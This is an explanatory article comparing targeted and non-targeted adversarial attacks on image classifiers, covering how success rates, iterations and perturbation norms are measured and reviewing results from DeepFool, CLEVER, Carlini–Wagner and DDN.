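# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks compared by success rate, iterations and perturbation size

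## What the two attack goals are and how they are measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually slight change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A non-targeted attack (many papers write "untargeted") succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers generally expect targeted attacks to fail more often, take more computation and need a larger change to the input. Whether an experiment confirms this depends a good deal on how it measures success, computation and the size of the change.

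In the current edition of its standard vocabulary for the field, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes both goals as "evasion", meaning attacks on a model already in use. It separates them by whether the attacker chooses a specific wrong class or accepts any wrong class. However, it defines an adversarial example in general as an input whose classification can change "to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which strictly fits only the targeted kind. Early work also focused on targeted attacks, with Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen class.

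The two goals coincide when a model has only two possible outputs. A malware detector labels each file "malicious" or "benign", so the only possible error on a malicious file is to label it benign, which is what the attacker wants. In biometrics, the non-targeted goal is called dodging (the system fails to recognise a person as themselves) and the targeted goal is called impersonation (the system accepts a person as a specific other person). Printed eyeglass frames, one of NIST's examples, can be used for either.

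### From pixels to a wrong label

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a class label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values, which most papers scale to between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. If a three-class model gives a photograph logits of 5 for robin, 3 for finch and 1 for jay, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the label is robin.

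In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave VGG-19, an older image network, a photograph that it labelled "robin" with 98.23% confidence. When they changed each pixel value by no more than 4/255, too little for a person to notice, the network gave a wrong label. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ.

To find such a perturbation they used the model's gradient. A loss function L measures how badly the model's output fits a given label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image holds one number per pixel value, and that number tells how fast the loss would rise if the value went up a little. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the one-step attack that Guo and colleagues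 ran, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the true label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the targeted version, which replaces the label y with the target label t and the plus sign with a minus sign. This version decreases the loss on the target class instead of increasing the loss on the true class.

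### The two goals as optimisation problems

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. In the definitions of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a non-targeted example satisfies C(x + δ) ≠ y and a targeted one satisfies C(x + δ) = t, where t is a class other than y. If the attacker may use a perturbation of size at most ε, the two searches are:

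- Non-targeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both attacks, x + δ must remain a valid image. A non-targeted attack lowers the true class's score relative to the others until any other class overtakes it, while a targeted attack raises the score of one chosen class until it beats all the others. In the bird photograph, robin scores 2 above finch and 4 above jay. A non-targeted attack therefore has to close the gap of 2 between robin and finch, but an attack with jay as its target has to close the gap of 4 and also raise jay above finch.

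The attacker can also look for the smallest δ that meets the condition, without fixing ε. Carlini and Wagner reformulate this problem so that gradient methods can be used. They subtract the logit of t from the largest logit among the other classes, then minimise the size of δ plus a constant times that difference. They search for a constant just large enough for the attack to succeed.

Every targeted success is also a non-targeted success, so the smallest perturbation that achieves the non-targeted goal is the smallest of the targeted minima. Measured results can differ because, as Dong and colleagues note, attacks usually can't solve either problem exactly and only approximate the solution. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that making one class less likely and making another more likely are not exact inverses, so a series of targeted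 runs sometimes works better than a single non-targeted one. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, say that a non-targeted attack can be carried out by targeting several classes in turn and keeping the smallest perturbation. For a model with 1,000 classes, targeting every incorrect class takes 999 runs.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

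Papers on images mostly use one of three norms to measure perturbation size. The L0 norm is the number of values changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. For an image of four values, the perturbation (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and an L∞ norm of 0.04. Adding 0.03 to all four values instead gives norms of 4, 0.06 and 0.03. The first perturbation is therefore smaller by L0 and L2, but the second is smaller by L∞.

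Papers can also calculate the same norm differently. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values change, while an earlier attack counted each changed value, which can triple the figure for the same image. L2 also grows with resolution when each value changes by the same amount. Changing all 150,528 values of the image above by 4/255 (about 0.016) gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares images of different sizes, so it divides the squared L2 norm by the number of values.

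### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

Experiments come in two designs. In one, the researcher fixes a perturbation budget ε and reports the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within that budget. In the other, the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches its goal on each input, and the researcher reports the mean or median size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who tested 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, warn that the two designs cannot be compared directly using the success rate and the median.

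Suppose, for example, that attack A needs perturbations of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 to succeed on five images, and attack B needs 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. A has the lower median, 1.0 against 1.2. At a budget of 1.5, B succeeds on all five images and A on three, but at a budget of 1.0, A succeeds on three and B on only one. Someone who reads "median 1.0" in one paper and "100% success at 1.5" in another cannot tell which attack is stronger, because each figure gives only one point on that attack's curve of success rate against perturbation size.

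Attacks are best compared by the whole curve of success rate against perturbation budget, ε. For an attack that finds minimum perturbations, counting the images whose perturbations fall below each value of ε gives this curve. For an attack that needs a budget in advance, Dong and colleagues run a binary search for the smallest ε that works on each image. Carlini and colleagues point out that with no limit on the budget, any sound attack should eventually succeed every time, so the size of the perturbation is the figure to report.

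Comparing the two goals also requires equal settings, but papers often change the settings along with the goal. On the same small-image model, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) used a budget of 0.03 for non-targeted attacks and 0.06 for targeted ones. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the testing library SecML-Torch, uses a budget of 0.1 and 5 steps for its non-targeted example, and 0.2 and 10 steps for its targeted one. With the library's own code, both attacks reach their goal on all five test images. These results are a fair demonstration of the software, but they don't show which goal is harder because the settings differ.

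### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, so effort is naturally measured in iterations, each of which is one gradient step that updates the perturbation. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Each submission is a query. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. It calls everything between full and minimal knowledge grey-box.

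Steps and queries measure different things. A score-based attacker may need many queries to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker gets from one backward pass. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that white-box attacks on common image benchmarks generally converged within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks could take over 100,000 queries. By 2025, NIST said that recent black-box techniques typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries. The meaning of "query" also varies between papers. Cinà and colleagues use it for white-box attacks too and count the forward and backward passes separately, so an ordinary gradient step counts as two queries.

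*BlackboxBench* (2023) explains that decision-based attacks don't naturally fit a fixed perturbation budget, because they start from an input the model already gets wrong and gradually move it closer to the original. For a targeted attack of this kind, the model must already assign the target label to the starting input.

A transfer attack uses no queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, and then tries it on the hidden model. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give both goals the same L∞ budget of 16/255 but allow 10 iterations on the surrogate for a non-targeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

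### Which class to aim at

A targeted result is hard to interpret without knowing how the target class was chosen. Carlini and Wagner use three rules. The average case picks a wrong class at random, while the best and worst cases attack every wrong class and keep the easiest and hardest, respectively. With 1,000 classes, attacking every wrong class takes a lot of computation, so they sample 100. The least likely class, which the model ranks last for the original image, can stand in for the hardest target and takes a single forward pass to find. Dong and colleagues draw the target at random, and Wang and colleagues use a dataset in which every image comes with a target label.

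The choice can matter more than the attack does. When Carlini and Wagner compared objective functions on a model of handwritten digits, two of them gave these results:

| Target | Gap in logits: mean L2 norm | Success | Gap in probabilities: mean L2 norm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 1.94 | 100% | 4.55 | 80% |
| Random wrong class | 3.47 | 100% | 3.22 | 44% |
| Hardest wrong class | 6.03 | 100% | 2.93 | 18% |

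With the objective built on logits, the mean perturbation roughly triples from the easiest target to the hardest. With the objective built on probabilities, the mean falls as targets get harder, because it covers only successful attacks and the difficult images drop out of it. The fall is not evidence that harder targets need smaller changes. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this figure a conditional average for the same reason. A mean perturbation is close to meaningless without a success rate beside it, especially for targeted attacks, which tend to fail more.

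### Counting successes

A non-targeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any label other than the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs the target label. If an attack aims to have a cat classified as a dog and the model outputs "deer", the attack has failed even though the model is wrong. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measures the two outcomes separately when it tests adversarial examples on a second model, using an "error rate" for any mistake and a "matching rate" for the intended one.

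An attack's success rate depends on whether it includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and a non-targeted attack turns 600 of those 800 into errors while the other 200 stay wrong. The success rate is 600/800, or 75%, if only the initially correct images count, and 800/1,000, or 80%, if all images count. Under the second method, the rate would be 20% with no attack at all. Targeted rates change much less when the target is random. With ten classes, an image that is already wrong carries the target label about one time in nine if the errors spread evenly, which adds about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, the effect is negligible. Counting all images therefore widens the apparent gap between the two goals. The exception is a targeted attack that uses the easiest target for each image. As Carlini and Wagner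 observe, if a classifier is right 80% of the time, such an attack needs no change in the other 20% of cases.

Papers differ in which images they count when calculating success rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images the model classified correctly before the attack, to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors. Dong and colleagues do the same for non-targeted attacks but divide targeted successes by all images. Cinà and colleagues use all images throughout. The choice matters most for defended models, which often lose accuracy on unaltered images. One defence in Dong and colleagues' benchmark classifies only 49.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, so if every image counted, a non-targeted attack would have a 51% success rate before changing any of them.

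Something similar probably affects the results of Wang and colleagues, whose formula counts any misclassification. Two of their non-targeted transfer attacks score 36.5% and 87.8% against VGG-16, an undefended network, and 39.7% and 42.9% against a model trained on adversarial examples. A floor near 40% would appear if the defended model already misread many of the unaltered images.

Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, avoids this problem. In the example of 1,000 images, it is 20% under either rule. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculate it as ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate on initially correct inputs, which here is 0.8 × 0.25. This conversion works only for the non-targeted goal. A targeted success rate of 30% does not show whether the model labelled the other 70% of inputs correctly or gave them a wrong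 label the attacker had not chosen.

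## What geometry implies about distance and success

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and two labels tie along the decision boundary between their regions. An adversarial perturbation moves the image across a boundary. A targeted attack may have to move the image farther than a non-targeted attack, because the target label's region may not be the nearest region with a wrong label.

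### Why the non-targeted minimum is never larger

Take one model, one norm and one input x that the model correctly labels y. Let d(t) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x the wrong label t, and let d be the size of the smallest that gives it any wrong label. Since every targeted success is also a non-targeted one, d is no larger than d(t), whichever t the attacker chose. In the other direction, the perturbation of size d must produce some particular wrong label s, so d(s) is no larger than d. Together these give:

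d = the smallest d(t) over all wrong classes t

Carlini and Wagner rely on this when they leave non-targeted attacks out of their experiments.

The same argument shows that an ideal non-targeted attack succeeds at least as often as an ideal targeted one over the same set of images, however the attacker picks the targets. An ideal attack always finds a perturbation within the budget ε if one exists. The targeted attack reaches target t when d(t) ≤ ε, and then d ≤ ε too, so the non-targeted attack also succeeds on that image. The two success rates are equal if the attacker picks the easiest target for each image.

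Along a straight line from the original image to a targeted example, the label changes from y to t. If the line crosses the region of a third class before reaching t, a non-targeted attack could have stopped there with a smaller perturbation. How much smaller depends on where the class boundaries are.

### The distance to a boundary

The distances are easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose logit for class k is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k. The weight vector w_k is the gradient of that logit. To bring class k level with the true class y, a perturbation δ has to close the gap f_y(x) − f_k(x), and it closes (w_k − w_y) · δ of it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the L2 norm of w_k − w_y times the L2 norm of δ. The smallest sufficient perturbation points along w_k − w_y, and its size is:

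distance to class k = (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_y‖

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this formula for each wrong class and take the smallest result as the non-targeted minimum. Here is an example with three wrong classes:

| Wrong class | Logit gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

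Class A is the runner-up because it has the smallest gap, but B is nearest because a step of the same length closes B's gap three times as fast as A's. A non-targeted attack needs a perturbation of at least 0.5, while the minimum for a targeted attack averages 1.0 over the three targets and reaches 1.5 for the farthest. With a budget of 0.7, a non-targeted attack succeeds, an attack on a random target succeeds one time in three, and an attack on C fails. With a budget of 1.5, all of them succeed, so their success rates no longer differ.

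If the perturbation is measured by another Lp norm, the denominator becomes the dual norm of the gradient difference, Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L∞ this is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount. The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. Suppose A's gradient difference consists of 16 entries of 0.5 and B's of a single entry of 6. Their L2 norms are 2 and 6, as in the table, but their L1 norms are 8 and 6. The L∞ distances are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so A becomes the nearest class.

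For a targeted attack, the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance. It finds the point where the target ties with the true class, but a third class may be ahead of both there, which isn't a problem for a non-targeted attack. If the three gradient differences in the table are at right angles, a move towards C leaves the gaps to A and B unchanged, and 1.5 is the exact distance. But if B and C have identical gradients, B's logit stays 6 above C's everywhere, and no perturbation produces the label C.

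Pixel values in images must also stay within their valid range. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, calculate the nearest point that satisfies both the boundary equation and the pixel limits, though sometimes no such point exists. They also note that finding the exact minimum for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

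### DeepFool and its targeted variants

A neural network's gradients change from point to point, so its boundaries are curved. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the formula, treats the network as linear around the current image. It uses the logits and gradients to estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class, moves the image to the nearest one and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point, where a different class may be nearest. At the end it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image over the boundary. DeepFool usually took fewer than three iterations on the networks of 2015.

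DeepFool is greedy and comes with no guarantee of finding the minimum perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested how far off it is. A minimum perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, so shrinking it at all should make it fail. On a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's perturbations kept working until they had shrunk to roughly 90% of their size. A minimum L2 perturbation also meets the boundary at a right angle, which many of DeepFool's did not. Adding a step that turns the perturbation towards that right angle reduced the median L2 norm from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

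DeepFool's median was therefore at least 50% too large. Croce and Hein attribute the excess to each step starting from the current image, with nothing to pull it back towards the original. Comparing DeepFool with a more accurate targeted attack will underestimate the advantage of the non-targeted goal.

The original DeepFool performs only non-targeted attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) adapts it by replacing the nearest class with a fixed target t and continuing until the model outputs t. Each iteration then needs gradients for only two classes. The user can also require a minimum confidence in the target label.

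In one example, DeepFool turned a goose into an albatross with a perturbation of 0.23% of the largest possible L2 distance. The targeted version turned the same goose into a mongoose with 1.57%, almost seven times as much. But the targeted version also had to reach 95% confidence, while DeepFool stopped at 49%. In another test, on ImageNet photographs, requiring 90% confidence raised the mean perturbation from 1.44% to 2.03%. The stricter confidence requirement probably explains some of the difference between the two goose attacks, but not most of it.

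Gajjar and colleagues developed an earlier version, Targeted DeepFool, which could get stuck before it reached the target. They added a recursive version that restarts from the partly altered image. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, Labib and colleagues report success rates of 77% for Targeted DeepFool and 94% for their own method. The update in Labib and colleagues' method still compares the target only with the original class, so it does not account for a third class that may have the highest score.

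### A lower bound for each goal

Any successful attack shows that the minimum perturbation is no larger than the one it found. To show that nothing smaller works, one needs a bound from below. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive one by replacing the fixed gradient difference in the linear formula with the largest one that occurs anywhere within a radius R of the image. Call this maximum M_t for target t. The gap can't close faster than M_t allows, so the target can't overtake the true class within a distance of:

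the smaller of (f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / M_t and R

The non-targeted bound is the smallest of the targeted bounds over all wrong classes, just as the minimum non-targeted perturbation is the smallest of the minimum targeted perturbations. On a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the distance to the boundary if R is large enough.

Computing M_t exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the CLEVER method estimates it by sampling. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, records the largest gradient norm in each batch and fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of M_t.

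They then compared the scores with perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on every image. In each cell below, the first figure is the mean L2 norm that the attack found and the second is the mean CLEVER score:

| Network | Classes | Runner-up as target | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 10 | 1.504 / 0.987 | 2.005 / 1.227 | 2.377 / 1.257 |
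| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10 | 0.188 / 0.123 | 0.372 / 0.146 | 0.836 / 0.156 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.287 / 0.234 | 0.595 / 0.466 | 0.628 / 0.524 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.212 / 0.134 | 0.647 / 0.299 | 0.767 / 0.357 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.190 / 0.144 | 0.603 / 0.439 | 0.837 / 0.617 |

The measured perturbation and the CLEVER score both rise from the runner-up to the least likely class on all five networks. On CIFAR-10, though, the perturbation more than quadruples while the score rises by about a quarter. This may be because the bound only considers where the target ties with the true class, and so misses the extra distance needed for the target to overtake other classes. Non-targeted attacks on the two small networks gave mean perturbations of 1.500 and 0.195, with CLEVER scores of 0.721 and 0.072. The 0.195 is slightly above the 0.188 for the runner-up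 on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't contradict the subset argument, because the non-targeted test used 100 images and the targeted test used 500.

CLEVER estimates a lower bound, and some of its scores are too high. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that the attack has already found. On Inception-v3, the score did so for 15% of images when the target was the runner-up class and 25% when it was the least likely class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimate of a bound gives no guarantee. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are uninformative, for example close to zero around the image, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. If masking makes the sampled gradients small, M_t is too small and the score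 is too large.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds to Goodfellow's objection by arguing that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples widely enough that it is likely to leave a masked region. It concedes that layers without usable gradients, such as one that rounds pixel values, need separate treatment. The objection stands because wide sampling isn't guaranteed to leave the masked region, but the scores are still useful for comparing targets on ordinary, undefended networks.

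### How the number of classes matters

With two classes, the nearest, random and furthest targets are the same. A toy model shows what happens as classes are added. Suppose the distances to the wrong classes are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K classes in total, the expected distance is 1/K to the nearest wrong class, 1/2 to a random one and (K − 1)/K to the furthest:

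| Classes | Nearest | Random | Furthest | Random ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 500 |

The random target gets no harder. The ratio grows because a larger number of draws is more likely to include a very small one.

Real networks show a much smaller ratio. Weng and colleagues found that a random target needed a perturbation 1.3 and 2.0 times as large as the runner-up did on the two ten-class networks, and 2.1 to 3.2 times as large on the three ImageNet networks. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because the runner-up isn't always the nearest class. The toy model unrealistically allows distances close to zero. If the distances range from 1 to 3 instead, the ratio is 1.7 with ten classes and levels off at 2 as the number of classes grows.

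It also treats the classes as independent, although many ImageNet classes are closely related, such as dog breeds. Suppose the 999 wrong classes form nine groups of 111, and all the classes in a group are equally far away. There are then only nine independent distances, so the ratio in the original model falls from 500 to 5.

Attacks themselves provide some evidence that classes relate in this way. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) uses distances between classes in a trained model to predict which wrong classes an attack is most likely to reach. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) finds that the pair of original and target classes matters when only one pixel may change, and that attacks can reach more target classes by changing three or five pixels. The relation isn't always symmetrical. On one CIFAR-10 network,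 ships were relatively easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were relatively hard to turn into ships.

The toy model also predicts that the non-targeted distance shrinks as classes are added, and several experiments support this. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports lower robustness with more classes on three image datasets, with some random variation. Datasets with more classes usually have more training images too, so *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeats the test on handwritten digits with the training set fixed at 10,000 images, and still finds that robustness falls as classes are added.

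In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested whether the extra boundaries explain the whole effect. They trained CIFAR-10 models on between two and ten labels by merging classes, but counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of one chosen class, so the number of boundaries that counted was the same for every model. Reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing them to four or two made the models considerably more robust. Training with more labels therefore seems to bring even the same boundary closer, an effect the toy model leaves out.

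*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a theoretical result that holds for any classifier, assuming that a smooth generator produces the images from vectors of random, normally distributed numbers. Each of K equally common classes occupies 1/K of the probability, and smaller regions have a larger share of their contents near an edge. The paper's formula implies that a change of length 1 to the random vector can change the label for at least 68% of images with two classes, 89% with ten and 98% with 1,000. A vector of 100 such numbers typically has a length of about 10. The result covers only non-targeted attacks, because being near an edge does not determine which class is on the other side.

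### Reaching any class by changing a few pixels

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that in a network with m classes, changing about m input values should be enough for a targeted attack to reach any class from any input. The argument applies to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions.

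The algorithm starts with the image x and any example z of the target class. As the input moves in a straight line from x to z, the network's outputs follow a path from the logits of x to those of z. The algorithm follows this output path while changing only m chosen pixels of x. Within one linear region, m adjustable inputs control m logits, so it can solve a system of m equations for the next move. When it enters a new region, it solves a new system. The L0 norm stays at m however many moves this takes, because the same pixels change each time. One extra pixel lets the algorithm get around places where it would otherwise get stuck.

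The researchers tested this on a small digit network with 784 inputs and ten classes. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits. They found no solutions with 10 pixels.

The method requires full knowledge of the network and lets pixel values go as far outside the range of a real image as necessary. The argument doesn't carry over to L2 or L∞, where repeated changes to the same pixels add up. Under L0 with unlimited pixel values, it suggests that changing the same number of pixels can be enough to reach any target class, though a non-targeted attack can still need far fewer. Shamir and colleagues cite the one-pixel attack, which changes the label of most CIFAR-10 test images.

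### Where the ordering has no force

The subset argument concerns the size of the smallest perturbation and doesn't determine how much computation it takes to find it. Without a confidence requirement, Labib and colleagues' targeted attack averaged 23 iterations on ImageNet, while DeepFool usually takes about two. But if DeepFool considers all 1,000 classes, two iterations require 2,000 class gradients, while 23 targeted iterations require 46. CleverHans lets the user reduce the number of classes DeepFool considers, so the gradient comparison depends on that setting.

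Imperfect algorithms can also hide or reverse the ordering. Weng and colleagues ran both Carlini and Wagner's attack and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which used a fixed list of perturbation budgets starting at 0.01. On MobileNet, the iterated attack gave a mean L∞ perturbation of 0.010 for the runner-up, the random target and the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave 0.006, 0.018 and 0.025, respectively. The runner-up's minimum was evidently below the smallest budget the iterated attack used, so that attack could not show that the runner-up was an easier target.

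In a transfer attack, the attacker minimises distances on the surrogate model. A non-targeted example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the hidden model's, while a targeted example pushed further may cause an error there even if it misses its target. Any example that hits its target on the hidden model also counts as an error on that model, but the attacker usually builds different examples for the two goals, so the surrogate's geometry does not determine which goal has the higher success rate.

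The argument also requires that every targeted success count as a non-targeted one. This doesn't hold in biometric verification, where a system decides whether two samples come from the same person. Impersonation starts with samples from two different people and dodging with two from the same person, so neither kind of success is a special case of the other.

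## The smallest perturbations found with full access to the model

The subset argument shows that the smallest non-targeted perturbation is no larger than the smallest targeted one, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. Measuring that requires running equally strong attacks for both goals on the same network. Carlini and Wagner published the main set of such measurements in 2016, covering three datasets and three norms, and later papers compare their attacks with those results.

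### How Carlini and Wagner search for a minimum

Their L2 attack minimises the sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · max(largest other logit − target logit, 0)

The second term is zero once the target class has the highest logit, after which only the size of the perturbation matters. If c is too small, the label never becomes the target. If c is too large, the early steps move straight towards the target regardless of size, and the search ends on a needlessly large perturbation. The attack repeats the optimisation with different values of c, using a binary search to find the smallest one that works. In a test of this rule, 70% of the perturbations were within 5% of the best found with any c, and 98% were within 30%.

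To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can be any real number. It starts from several random points because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum and miss the smallest perturbation. Finally, it rounds the pixel values to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file and adjusts the image if rounding has made the attack fail.

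The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run it freezes the pixel whose change contributes least, and it stops when changing the remaining pixels can no longer produce an adversarial example. The L∞ attack replaces the size term with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Inception v3 network had classified all the ImageNet images correctly. For each image, they recorded results for the easiest, average and hardest target.

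| Dataset | Norm | Non-targeted or easiest target | Random target | Hardest or least likely target | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
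| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |

The attack reached its goal on 100% of images in every case in this table. Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the targeted and non-targeted results differ only in how large it was.

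The ImageNet rows are somewhat ambiguous. The paper's table labels the columns "untargeted" and "least likely", but its text omits non-targeted attacks and describes using the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly sampled classes. If the text is right, the first figure is somewhat too large, because the sample may not include the nearest class, and the hardest of all 999 targets would need a larger perturbation than the last figure.

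### Reading the ratios

In each norm the ratios rise from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. ImageNet's larger number of classes probably explains part of the second rise, but it can't explain the first, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of its easiest-target perturbations were zero because the images were already misclassified. Excluding those zeros would raise the easiest-target L2 mean from 0.17 to about 0.21 and lower the ratio for a random target from 1.9 to roughly 1.6.

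The L∞ ratios on ImageNet are probably too low, because the non-targeted figure of 0.004 could not have been any lower. It is one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can hold. Carlini and Wagner's targeted means of 0.006 and 0.01 are about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so some targets must have needed more than a flip of each pixel's lowest bit, contrary to their remark that this is enough to produce any desired label.

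The L0 ratio of 108 is the least reliable. The attack changed 0.05% of the image's pixels in the easiest case and 5.8% in the hardest. It drops pixels one at a time from the set it changes until it can't drop any more, but a different, smaller set might also work. If the search overshoots the smallest set by a larger factor on harder targets, the ratio is too high.

### A stronger search narrows the gap

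This did happen with the L2 figures. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that keeps a current radius instead of a constant c. At each iteration, it steps along the gradient and then places the result at that radius from the original image. The radius shrinks by 5% if the image meets the goal and grows by 5% if not. The search therefore repeatedly crosses the boundary, using the gradient steps to find a closer place to cross.

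The DDN experiments also used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 and 100 random targets per image. The non-targeted runs were separate attacks with a non-targeted loss, so there is no doubt about that column. The table gives mean L2 norms:

| Iterations | Non-targeted | Random target | Hardest of 100 targets | Random ÷ non-targeted | Hardest ÷ non-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
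| 100 | 0.383 | 1.026 | 1.707 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 0.375 | 0.902 | 1.363 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.362 | 0.844 | 1.224 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

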